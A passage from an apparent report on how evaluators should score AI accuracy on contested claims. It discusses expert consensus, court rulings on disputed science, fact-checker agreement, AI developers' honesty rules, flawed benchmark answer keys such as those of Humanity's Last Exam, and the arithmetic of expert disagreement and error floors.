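2. The evidence appears to come from several different methods that point the same way, so an error in one method is unlikely to explain the agreement.
3. The people who agree are socially diverse. For instance, they work in both public and private institutions and differ in their politics, so a shared interest is unlikely to explain the agreement.

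The claim that dark matter exists meets the second condition well, because astronomers infer it from the rotation of galaxies, the bending of light around clusters and the radiation left over from the early universe. Astrobiologists' belief that extraterrestrial life is likely meets it less well, because they infer it from what we know about planets and chemistry. An evaluator who looked only at how many experts agree would miss this difference.

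Miller's conditions are hard for an outsider to apply. The experts themselves largely decide whether two methods are independent, and if they all share a mistaken assumption, their evidence may seem to fit together better than it does. The conditions are more useful for spotting a suspicious consensus, such as one confined to a drug manufacturer's employees, than for confirming a good one.

### Whether two people can disagree without either being wrong

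All four standards assume there is something to be wrong about. Max Kölbel questioned this for some subjects in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004). He called a disagreement faultless when one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake.

There is a simple argument that two people can't disagree without one of them being mistaken. Suppose Ana believes that a wine is delicious and Ben believes that it isn't. The wine either is delicious or isn't, so one of them believes something untrue and has therefore made a mistake. Kölbel answered that in matters of taste a claim can be true from one person's perspective and untrue from another's, and that people make a mistake only if they believe something untrue from their own perspective. Critics may reply that Ana and Ben are then just reporting their own reactions and don't really disagree.

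An evaluator doesn't need to resolve this dispute. On either view, it would be a mistake to mark "this wine is delicious" or "the pleasure of a daily glass is worth the risk" as a factual error. Kölbel's argument doesn't extend to MOND, because the laws of motion don't vary with perspective. If one astrophysicist accepts MOND and another rejects it, one of them believes something false. Both may still have reasoned well from the available evidence, in which case one has made an error by the truth standard, but perhaps neither has by the confidence standard.

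### Unsettled science in US courts

Companies sometimes sue over scientific statements they consider false, so judges have had to decide when such a statement is legally false. Judge Gerard Lynch addressed this question for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013). ONY and its rival Chiesi sold surfactants, which help premature babies' lungs work. Chiesi sponsored a study whose authors reported that ONY's product was associated with a 49.6 per cent greater likelihood of death than Chiesi's. ONY sued Chiesi, its US distributor Cornerstone and the authors, among others, for false advertising.

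ONY argued that the authors had drawn the wrong conclusion, not that they had invented data. It said the error came from leaving out how long the babies stayed in hospital, which would have shown readers that the babies given Chiesi's product had a better chance of survival to begin with.

The Second Circuit upheld a district court's dismissal of the case. Lynch accepted that scientific conclusions are in principle verifiable, but held that when scientists are still debating them, the law should treat them as "more closely akin to matters of opinion". This protection applies only if the data are not fraudulent, the authors describe their data and methods accurately, and the scientific disagreement is legitimate. The authors had helped their case by disclosing their ties to Chiesi and writing that differences in dosage were the most likely explanation for their result. The companies could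 also promote the paper's findings, as long as they did not misrepresent its conclusions.

The Second Circuit thus asked whether the authors had reported their evidence honestly, rather than applying the truth standard. Its test is closer to the source and confidence standards. But the ruling was about when people can sue. A conclusion that a court refuses to punish can still be false, and Lynch expected other scientists to expose it if it was.

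Lawyers disagreed about the ruling's significance. The Digital Media Law Project's *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion* criticised it for further blurring the line between fact and opinion. The Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Second Circuit Holds Controverted Scientific Article Non-Actionable Opinion* argued that it was not novel, since a 1994 decision had already rejected the idea that an academic article could by itself be false advertising. The legal scholar Tushnet (2013), in *Disputed scientific conclusions not actionable under Lanham Act*, noted that some of the opinion's language might limit the ruling to claims made to specialised audiences.

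Later cases point that way. In *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), the Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, upheld a verdict against companies whose advertisements said that a competitor's plastic could release chemicals that act like oestrogen. The companies argued that scientists were still debating the matter, but the court refused to give advertisements the protection that journal articles receive. In *Pacira BioSciences v. American Society of Anesthesiologists* (2023), the Third Circuit protected journal articles that questioned the benefits of a painkiller.

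Lynch's reasons for tolerating a disputed conclusion in a journal depend on readers being able to examine the data and methods for themselves. A chatbot that tells a parent which surfactant is safer usually provides neither, and the parent couldn't evaluate them anyway, so those reasons don't apply to that conversation.

### Fact-checkers and the single verdict

Journalists who check politicians' statements usually rate each one, often on a scale from true to false. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that this practice assumes political facts are never open to interpretation. They objected that fact-checkers rate predictions before the events happen, judge disputed claims about causes as if they were simple facts, and give a single rating to statements that contain several claims.

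Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that Uscinski and Butler had overgeneralised and included outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently. She also presented a study in which established fact-checkers reached highly consistent verdicts. Uscinski answered that shared political bias could explain this consistency just as well as shared access to the truth. Agreement between fact-checkers is reassuring only if something other than their common outlook produced it. Miller raised the same difficulty about scientific consensus.

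Later studies found very different levels of agreement. Chloe Lim (2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that both had checked only about one statement in ten. Their agreement on those statements, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two outlets agreed more often on plain truths and falsehoods than on statements in the middle of the scale. Sian Lee and colleagues (2023) compared PolitiFact with Snopes, a site known for checking rumours, and found only one conflicting verdict among 749 matching claims.

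The studies agree more than these figures suggest. Lee and colleagues disregarded minor differences in ratings, such as "true" against "mostly true", while many of the disagreements Lim found were between neighbouring ratings. Viral rumours are also more often plainly false than politicians' statements are. Fact-checkers seem reliable at identifying clear falsehoods but much less reliable at grading partial truths. Uscinski and Butler's criticism is therefore strongest for causal claims and predictions, and fairly weak for invented quotations.

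### Wikipedia's rule on due weight

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to represent the significant views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence in those sources, not to decide which experts are right. A view's popularity among editors or the general public doesn't count. Editors may state uncontested facts in Wikipedia's own voice but must attribute seriously contested claims to those who make them. A view held by an extremely small minority generally doesn't belong in an article on the main topic, even if an editor can prove it.

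An editor would therefore correct the unattributed statement about MOND and keep the attributed one. The rule also covers a problem that none of the four standards detects. "Some doctors think that vaccines cause autism" is true, because a few do, but an article that gave half its space to their view would badly mislead its readers. An AI system's answer can mislead in the same way, and a checker that scores each claim separately will miss the problem, so an evaluator applying due weight has to judge the answer as a whole.

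The main objection to Wikipedia's rule, as to the consensus standard, is that Wikipedia will repeat experts' mistakes until reliable sources correct them. Accepting this drawback is reasonable for an encyclopaedia whose volunteers often cannot evaluate new research, but less clearly so for an AI system that can read the underlying studies.

### Current rules for AI models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the current version was announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of its five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that rule, a model makes an error if it states MOND as fact while its own confidence is low. But a model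 that is sincerely but unjustifiably confident has reported its own state accurately, so the evaluator still needs to compare its confidence with the evidence.

OpenAI (2025) gave a more concrete example in the October 2025 version of its Spec. A user who gets dizzy when standing up asks what is wrong. The Spec marks "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation, while an acceptable answer explains that this sudden drop in blood pressure is the typical cause, lists what can bring it on and says when to see a doctor. Since the flat diagnosis may well be true, the confidence standard can explain the violation but the truth standard cannot. However, the example comes from a rule about leaving definitive advice to licensed professionals, which would apply even to a very accurate model.

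Versions from 2025 also ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking works well when the evaluator knows the right answer, but the flat statement about MOND could rank either best or worst.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the current text philosophically and practically similar to the old one, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. OpenAI had already added guidance in August 2026 on how to handle "false or unsupported premises" in a user's question, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The distinction between false and unsupported is useful here because a user who takes MOND for granted is relying on a premise that experts dispute, not one they have shown to be false.

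Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its models. It asks Claude to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match the evidence and reasoning behind a claim, and it allows Claude to disagree with experts. It also says Claude should give balanced information where reasonable people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, and gives the ethics of abortion as an example. Where the evidence is clear, as it is for the roundness of the Earth, the constitution's other example, Claude should speak plainly even if some people dislike the answer.

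MOND falls between these examples. Under Anthropic's rules, endorsing it outright would be an error if the evidence didn't justify that much confidence, but contradicting most astrophysicists would not in itself be an error. This avoids penalising a model for reaching the right answer before the experts do, but it also gives a model a justification for ignoring them when it is wrong, so much depends on how well the model weighs evidence.

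A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models the government buys to be truthful, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". By this rule, the flat statement about MOND is an error because it leaves out the uncertainty, and the attributed statement is acceptable.

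The order does not specify who decides which information is reliable. Its examples of failure include an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers, but this offers little help in judging a claim that physicists dispute. In December 2025, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the requirements into contracts and to obtain vendor documentation and a way for users to report problems. The guidance did not specify which answers count as correct, so two agencies could buy the same model and disagree about whether it complies.

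### Picking a standard for an evaluation

On contested questions, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government all come closest to using the confidence standard. That standard is right for open questions because a model can meet it even when nobody knows the answer. It is a poor choice for settled questions, because a model should not get credit for caution when it says "the Earth may be round".

Where specialists agree for good reasons, an evaluator can use their consensus as a proxy for truth and count statements that contradict it as factual errors. On open questions, the evaluator should count claims that go beyond the evidence and false reports of what experts believe. The evaluator should count incorrect citations separately, because a true statement with the wrong reference needs a different correction from a false statement. Value judgements should not affect the factual score.

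This approach still requires someone to decide which questions are open, and a developer could lower its model's measured error rate by labeling claims the model gets wrong as contested. Evaluators can prevent this by classifying the claims before they see the model's answers.

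## Writing the answer key and counting what it leaves out

Most benchmark makers leave out contested claims. They write their own questions, so they can choose ones with a single undisputed answer. This makes scoring easier and fairer, but a model's score in nutrition may then come entirely from questions that nutritionists don't argue about.

### Questions with one undisputed answer

In 2024 Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each had to have "a single, indisputable answer" that would not change over time. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct, so they had to ask for the city or the company. A second person answered every question without seeing the first answer, and the team kept only the questions on which the two agreed. After a further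 check of 1,000 questions, the team estimated that about 3 per cent of the set had a fault, such as ambiguous wording or websites that contradicted one another.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) set much the same condition for 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in domains such as law, health, business and the humanities. Every question needed "a singular correct answer" and had to contain all the necessary context. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of very hard academic questions organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. Reviewers had to look for "an objectively correct, univocal answer", and HLE accepted no questions about ethics. The later version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), also bars contributors from submitting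 "subjective interpretations".

These rules exclude only the parts of a discipline that people argue about. One example in Jackson and colleagues' grading instructions is the question of who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the answer is Carl Ginet. In the thought experiment, a driver passing through an area full of barn façades looks at the one real barn. Philosophers disagree about whether the driver knows that it is a barn, so the benchmark could not include a question about that. A model could therefore get a perfect score in philosophy by knowing who proposed which ideas.

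Question writers can also remove a dispute by specifying whose view counts. In one HLE question, the model must identify the closed syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 according to the latest research by Geoffrey Khan and three other named scholars. This wording gives the question one answer even if other Hebraists would divide the syllables differently. The question tests whether the model can report what these scholars think, which is close to the source standard.

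### Filtering and scoring in AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write questions from authoritative sources, then revise or remove the ambiguous ones. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many correct answers, so GPT-5 narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The filter removed a question about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at 70 cents a pound because it could not be made unambiguous.

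The wording is at fault in both examples. A rule that requires a single correct answer should also remove clearly worded questions on which experts disagree. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many questions they removed for either reason, in total or by field, so readers can't tell whether they removed half of the candidate questions in law or almost none.

The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, is

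100(c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

where c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of questions that the model declined to answer. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 50 right, 10 partially right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20. Its index is 100 × (50 − 20)/100 = 30. If it had guessed at those 20 and got five right, its accuracy would have risen from 50 to 55 per cent, but its index would have fallen to 100 × (55 − 35)/100 = 20.

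The index therefore discourages guessing but gives no credit for knowing that a question is disputed. If a contested question got past the filter, a model that replied "experts disagree" would score zero at best, the same as a model that knew nothing about the subject.

Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark launched in 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. By September 2026 the top index was 44. In October Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, removed questions that had become too easy, and the current version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On that version's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Most models score lower on the new version than on the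 old one, so the rise from 44 to 54 probably understates the improvement.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index because it gives few wrong answers, although Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68 per cent of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model, but its index of 46 means it also gets about 22 per cent wrong. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it gets about 59 per cent right and only 5 per cent wrong, and mostly declines to answer the rest.

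None of this shows how well the models handle contested claims. The published chart of results by domain does not show it either, because its colours only rank the models within each domain. A reader can see which model is best at law, but not whether models make more mistakes in law than in health.

### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

A benchmark can contain disputed answers even when its makers try to exclude them. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published a check of HLE's text-only questions in chemistry and biology. Its experts and software found that peer-reviewed research directly conflicted with 29 per cent of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* was one news report of the result. But some of the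 examples that FutureHouse published are more clearly wrong than others:

- The answer key gave one hour as the time limit for using a single-dose ampoule after opening it. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the pharmacy standard as requiring immediate use, with the one-hour limit applying only to vials. If they are right, the key was simply wrong.
- The key said that adult snakeflies had been recorded feeding on nectar. FutureHouse could not find such a record, though one may exist.
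- The key named oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. Scientists have only ever made five atoms of it, they expect it to be a solid, and some doubt that it is noble. The answer depends on what counts as a noble gas and as part of the Earth.

FutureHouse blamed the incentives for question writers. HLE's organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted only questions that leading models failed. If a writer's answer was wrong, a model that gave the right answer would appear to fail, and the question would go on to human review. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models, of which about 13,000 succeeded. If 5 per cent of the attempts, or 3,500, came with a wrong answer and all of them appeared to stump the models, wrong answers would have made up 27 per cent of the questions that reached reviewers. The reviewers were poorly placed to catch them all, because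 their instructions did not require them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

Phan and colleagues responded with their own review and added the results to their paper. Experts disagreed with the key on 15.4 per cent of HLE's questions overall and on about 18 per cent in biology, chemistry and health. Phan and colleagues pointed out that other difficult benchmarks have similar rates and that physicians often disagree about complex health topics. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that many of the questions lacked the single, unambiguous answers that HLE's own rules required.

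They also showed how much the rate depends on the rule for counting disagreement. When one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's approach, the rate in biology, chemistry and health rose from 18 to 25 per cent. This happens because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of sound answers, independently of each other. At least one will reject 19 per cent of sound answers, but both will reject only 1 per cent. A one-dissenter rule therefore flags more good answers as well as more bad ones. The same kind of disagreement among the experts who score a system creates an error floor, the lowest failure rate that any system can reach.

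Much of the gap between 18 and 29 per cent could therefore come from the counting rule. The two reviews also covered different sets of questions, and neither figure is a count of proven mistakes.

### Rechecking every question

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 public questions in HLE. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, so they had a stake in how the exam was marked. They examined each item's question, final answer and written solution separately.

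In the first stage, outside experts judged each part of an item, and several AI models attempted the question eight times. Alibaba's own experts passed an item only if they had positive reasons to think that both the question and the answer were sound. Just 668 items passed.

In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs that would not change what each question was meant to test. Alibaba's experts chose or combined the proposals and checked the result. They repaired 1,143 items, and the remaining 689, or 28 per cent, stayed uncertain.

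Some of the repairs corrected plain mistakes. One question described complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most of the muscles moving the eye, and the original key placed the damage in the reticular formation. The nerve starts in the midbrain, so the corrected answer is "midbrain". The repair to a computing question was less clear-cut. The question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words for a target model to accept or reject. It asked how often the target would accept the proposals if the same model played both roles. The original answer was "less than always", because small numerical differences arise when the model runs on real chips. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always", which is correct in theory, but an engineer might defend the original.

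Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the written solution, which has no effect on a model's score, so it does not follow that 46 per cent of HLE's answers were wrong.

### Wrong answers and undecided ones

The items that failed the first stage had different problems in different fields. The table shows what the reviewers concluded about their final answers.

| Field | Answer correct | Answer wrong | Undecided |
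|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.6% | 36.8% | 3.6% |
| Biology and medicine | 58.6% | 38.2% | 3.2% |
| Chemistry | 67.3% | rest wrong or undecided | |
| Computer science and AI | 65.1% | rest wrong or undecided | |
| Physics, engineering, humanities and social science, other | under 30% each | the remainder | about two-thirds to three-quarters |

The reviewers could nearly always reach a decision in mathematics and biology, and they often decided that the answer key was wrong. They usually could not decide in engineering and the humanities. They also judged about two-thirds of the written solutions wrong in mathematics and in biology and medicine, but in engineering and the humanities they marked almost none wrong and left roughly three-quarters undecided.

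The data do not support the conclusion that answer keys in settled fields contain mistakes while those in contested fields contain questions that nobody can answer, partly because the percentages cover only items that failed the first check. If ten out of 100 questions in a field failed and seven of those were undecided, the table would show 70 per cent undecided, though the figure for all 100 questions would be 7 per cent.

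Physics also doesn't fit the idea that contestedness explains the undecided answers. Its answers were undecided about as often as those in the humanities. But in the data from Lamers and colleagues, papers in the physical sciences contain far fewer signals of disagreement than biomedical ones, so physics should have had fewer undecided answers than biology.

Some of the uncertainty in the humanities comes from a policy. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could reliably settle what was correct. They put items from fields with "weak verification boundaries or subjective conventions" in the uncertain set. A history question could end up there because of its field, even if a historian could have settled it quickly.

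Zhai and colleagues put an item in the uncertain set if settling it would require unusual assumptions, an authoritative outside reference, expertise they lacked or the resolution of a dispute among experts. Only the last of these is contestedness, so an item can be in the set even if it has a determinate answer. They labeled each uncertain item with the source of the uncertainty, so someone could count how many items in each field are there because experts disagree. We would learn more about contested fields from that count than from the percentages in the table.

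### How much the corrections changed the scores

Zhai and colleagues tested leading models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. For the seven models in their results table, accuracy rose by about 8 to 12 percentage points on the whole set and by 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been changed. GPT-5.2 went from 33 to 43 per cent on the whole set and from 14 to 52 per cent on the repaired items.

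These two gains give a rough estimate of the share of items that were repaired. If accuracy on the unchanged items stayed the same, the gain on the whole set should equal the gain on the repaired items multiplied by their share of the set. For GPT-5.2 that share is 9.95/38.04, or 26 per cent, and it is the same for four of the other six models. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore seem to have had a fault in the question or the answer serious enough to correct.

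The gains may be somewhat too large. Alibaba's experts made the final decisions, but AI models helped find suspicious items and suggest repairs, so the new key may favour answers that models tend to give. Such a bias could explain why all seven models scored higher on the repaired items than on the whole set. FutureHouse's explanation could also account for this, since a question that entered the exam only because its key was wrong may not be very hard.

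The corrections hardly affected the ranking of the models. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, Grok 4.1 stayed last, and no model overtook another. But among the repaired items, accuracy rose most in physics and in biology and medicine, and less in chemistry and computer science. A faulty key can therefore be good enough for choosing between models and still misrepresent which fields are difficult for them.

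A faulty answer key can also make models look overconfident. On the repaired items, the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 to 28 on a 100-point scale. In some of those cases, the model had been confident and right, but the old key had marked it wrong.

### Recording exclusions by field

Evaluators often drop questionable items. Scale AI reports that HLE's organisers cut its public set from 2,700 questions to 2,500 after community feedback and the removal of questions that models could answer by searching. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of chemistry and biology questions, and Artificial Analysis now uses a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. Such sets give more trustworthy scores on the questions that remain. But if disputed questions are removed along with faulty ones, each new version covers less of what experts argue about, and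 readers can't tell this from the scores.

Evaluators can prevent this by keeping a record of what they exclude:

1. Collect candidate claims in the same way in every field, with a similar mix of textbook knowledge and recent research, and count them before removing any.
2. For each claim removed or reworded, record the field and the main reason: unclear wording, a wrong answer, missing evidence, disagreement among experts, an answer that changes over time, a value judgement, or a question that was too easy.
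3. Use a separate label for claims that nobody qualified has examined, so that a shortage of reviewers does not look like a dispute.
4. Have two people assign the reasons independently for a sample of claims, without seeing any model's answers, and report how often they agree.
5. Keep the disputed claims as a separate test, with a key that describes the main positions and how much support each one has.
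6. Publish the counts by field next to the scores, and update both whenever the key changes.

Readers can use the counts to judge how far to trust a score as a description of the field. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 claims each in chemistry and nutrition, removes the disputed ones, and finds that a model gets 90 per cent of the rest right in both fields. The last column shows the range of scores the model could have received with the disputed claims included, from failing all of them to passing all of them.

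| Field | Claims kept | Removed as disputed | Removed for other reasons | Score on kept claims | Possible score with disputed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 900 | 30 | 70 | 90% | 87–90% |
| Nutrition | 500 | 350 | 150 | 90% | 53–94% |

The published scores would be identical, but the chemistry score would cover nearly the whole field, while a model could earn the nutrition score and still mishandle every disputed claim.

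## Collecting expert verdicts and calculating the failures that disagreement causes

An evaluator who keeps disputed claims in a test needs experts to judge them, and the experts won't all give the same verdict. Whether a system fails a check can depend on which expert judged the claim. The evaluator can use simple arithmetic to calculate how many failures come from this disagreement alone.

### The error floor

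Suppose that a share p of a field's experts would give the same verdict on a claim, where p is more than half, and that the evaluator picks one expert at random to check it. A system that gives the majority verdict fails with probability 1 − p. No system that has to give one verdict can do better, because the minority verdict fails with probability p and switching between the two gives a rate in between. The lowest expected failure rate for a whole test, its error floor, is the average of 1 − p over its claims.

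In two invented fields, A and B, experts split either 60/40 or 98/2 on every claim. They split 60/40 on 10 per cent of the claims in field A and on half the claims in field B.

- Field A: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.058, or 5.8 per cent
- Field B: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21, or 21 per cent

A system that always gave the majority verdict in both fields would still fail more than three times as often in field B. In this sense, contested fields by their nature produce more failed checks.

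The floor applies only to a system that has to take a side. A model that writes its own text can report that experts are split, which both camps might accept, or it can avoid the question.

Evaluators seldom know p, but they can estimate the floor from how often two experts disagree. Two randomly chosen experts give different verdicts on a claim with probability 2p(1 − p). Because p is between one half and 1, the floor is between half this rate and the full rate. In field B, two experts would disagree on 26 per cent of claims, so an evaluator who knew only that figure could place the floor between 13 and 26 per cent.

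### Majority votes

Evaluators often ask several experts and use the majority verdict. On a 98/2 claim, a panel of three finds the field's majority view 99.9 per cent of the time. On a 60/40 claim it does much worse:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The first term is the chance that all three experts hold the majority view, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. A panel of eleven finds the majority view about 75 per cent of the time, and a panel would need about 65 experts to reach 95 per cent.

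| Experts per claim | Chance of finding the majority view on a 60/40 claim | Error floor, field A | Error floor, field B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5.8% | 21% |
| 3 | 65% | 3.6% | 17.7% |
| 11 | 75% | 2.5% | 12.3% |

These figures hold only if the experts judge independently. Eleven experts from one department may share the same training, in which case their verdicts would reveal less about the field than the table suggests.

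A bigger panel lowers the floor, but it can also make the score less informative. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that evaluators should usually score a system against each person separately and average the results. They proved that majority votes can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a test has 40 claims on which experts split 98/2 and 60 claims on which they split 60/40. One system gives the majority verdict only on the 98/2 claims, and another gives it only on the 60/40 claims. Scored against individual experts, the first system averages about 63 per cent and the second about 37 per cent. Scored against the majority verdict of a very large panel, the first gets 40 per cent and the second gets 60 per cent, even though the second is wrong on every near-unanimous claim.

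Resnick and colleagues make an exception for questions that have an objective answer, if a mistake is equally harmful whether or not the answer was obvious. For example, a missed tumour harms the patient just as much even if most radiologists would have missed it too. In such cases, an evaluator should score against the truth, which for a tumour may eventually be revealed by a biopsy. If nobody can establish the truth, no panel size is guaranteed to give the right score. Even with an answer key that is 90 per cent correct, a system that scores 90 per cent against it could be right anywhere from 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

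They consider such cases uncommon, but open scientific questions can easily be among them. For example, the laws of motion either change at low accelerations or they don't, and astrophysicists can't settle the question by voting. Still, contradicting what 98 per cent of experts believe is usually worse than picking the less popular side of a close dispute. Scoring a model against individual experts reflects this difference, so it is the better default for contested fields.

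### Cohen's kappa

Two experts who each mark 95 per cent of claims as supported will agree most of the time even if they never read the claims. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of claims on which the two experts agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned verdicts at random in their usual proportions.

The correction makes kappa very sensitive to lopsided verdicts. In both of these invented examples, two experts check 100 claims and agree on 90 of them.

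| Example | Both say supported | Both say unsupported | They differ | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Lopsided | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 |

In the lopsided example, each expert supports 95 claims and rejects five that the other supports. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, slightly more than their actual agreement of 0.90.

Some researchers therefore prefer a different correction, Gwet's AC1, which would be 0.80 in the balanced example and 0.89 in the lopsided one. *LP-Eval* (2026) reports an AC1 of 0.96 between a law student and a researcher with a law doctorate who rated legal propositions written by AI. Most of the ratings were positive. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) uses a related measure for AI summaries of court judgments, on the grounds that kappa is unstable when most items get the same rating.

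This is reasonable, but the low kappa in the lopsided example is also a warning. The two experts never marked the same claim as unsupported, so there is no evidence that they can recognise unsupported claims. A high AC1 would hide that. The error floor depends on how often experts disagree, so raw agreement is the right figure for calculating it, and neither correction is needed.

### Five fields in SciFactCheck

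Abu Ahmad and colleagues are among the few to have measured both AI accuracy and expert agreement across several fields. Their benchmark, SciFactCheck, has 500 topics in each of five fields. They took the topics from survey papers with more than 100 citations. In arts and humanities they found too few such papers, so they used articles from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Each of 18 models wrote a 200-word paragraph on every topic, then listed references for it. The prompts included no source material, although two models were built to look up documents. The models were mostly small, and none is close to the best available now.

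Two automatic checks scored the paragraphs. The open-source version of FActScore compared each claim with the survey paper or encyclopedia article, and the check by Song and colleagues compared it with Google results from the past year. Both gave lower scores in the social sciences and humanities. The Google-based check gave its highest scores in the life sciences and its lowest in the humanities.

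Abu Ahmad and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that models make more mistakes in contested fields. Fields differ in what counts as a scientific fact and in how much good evidence is publicly available. In arts and humanities, Facebook supplied evidence more often than any other website. A correct claim about a minor philosopher could easily fail if the checker had only social media posts as evidence.

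They also asked people to judge 958 claims made by two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar. Two annotators per field decided whether each claim was a checkable scientific statement and, if so, whether the reference material supported it. The table shows how often the annotators agreed on support when both thought a claim was checkable, and how well the automatic checks matched the human judgments.

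| Field | Raw agreement between annotators | Kappa between annotators | Kappa, people and Google-based check | Kappa, people and FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 85% | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Arts and humanities | 73% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Engineering | 72% | 0.39 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 69% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Physical sciences and mathematics | 61% | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
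| All fields | 72% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The humanities have by far the lowest kappa but the second-highest raw agreement. The physical sciences have the lowest raw agreement. Lopsided verdicts explain part of the difference, but not all of it. On the topic of Frantz Fanon, the two humanities annotators agreed on all 14 claims, yet kappa was recorded as zero because their verdicts didn't vary. The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 71 per cent in the humanities and 65 per cent in the life sciences. Even at the life sciences' level of chance agreement, kappa in the humanities would have been only about 0.23.

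The low figure for the physical sciences reflects the choice of topics. Abu Ahmad and colleagues limited the topics in every field except arts and humanities to match their annotators' expertise. For the physical sciences and mathematics, this meant computer science, specifically language processing. All ten topics they selected concerned artificial intelligence, so the figure doesn't measure how much physicists disagree. The annotators agreed on only three of 20 claims about video diffusion models, which generate video.

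A more basic problem is that each field had only one pair of annotators, so nobody can tell whether they disagreed because the field is contested or because they read the instructions differently. The ten annotators were volunteers. Three had only a bachelor's degree in their field, five had a master's and two had a doctorate. Many of their disagreements were about wording. One claim said that migration caused by climate change "can create fertile ground for conflict". One annotator took "conflict" to mean any social tension, and the other found the claim too vague to check. Political scientists who agreed completely about migration could still disagree about how to judge that claim.

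The automatic checks did poorly too. FActScore agreed with people barely more often than chance. The Google-based check did better, with a raw agreement of 69 per cent, close to the 72 per cent that the annotators reached with each other. Some of its agreement with them may come from shared evidence, because they had used its search results as their main reference. When annotators agree this little with each other, a checker's low agreement with them is weak evidence that the checker is bad.

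### Physicians grading answers to health questions

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a much larger set of expert verdicts. Physicians judged whether AI answers to health questions met criteria such as asking for missing information or telling the user to seek emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. Most answers had two graders per criterion, and the graders disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. The error floor is between about 11 and 22 per cent by the rule above. GPT-4.1, acting as an automatic grader, agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

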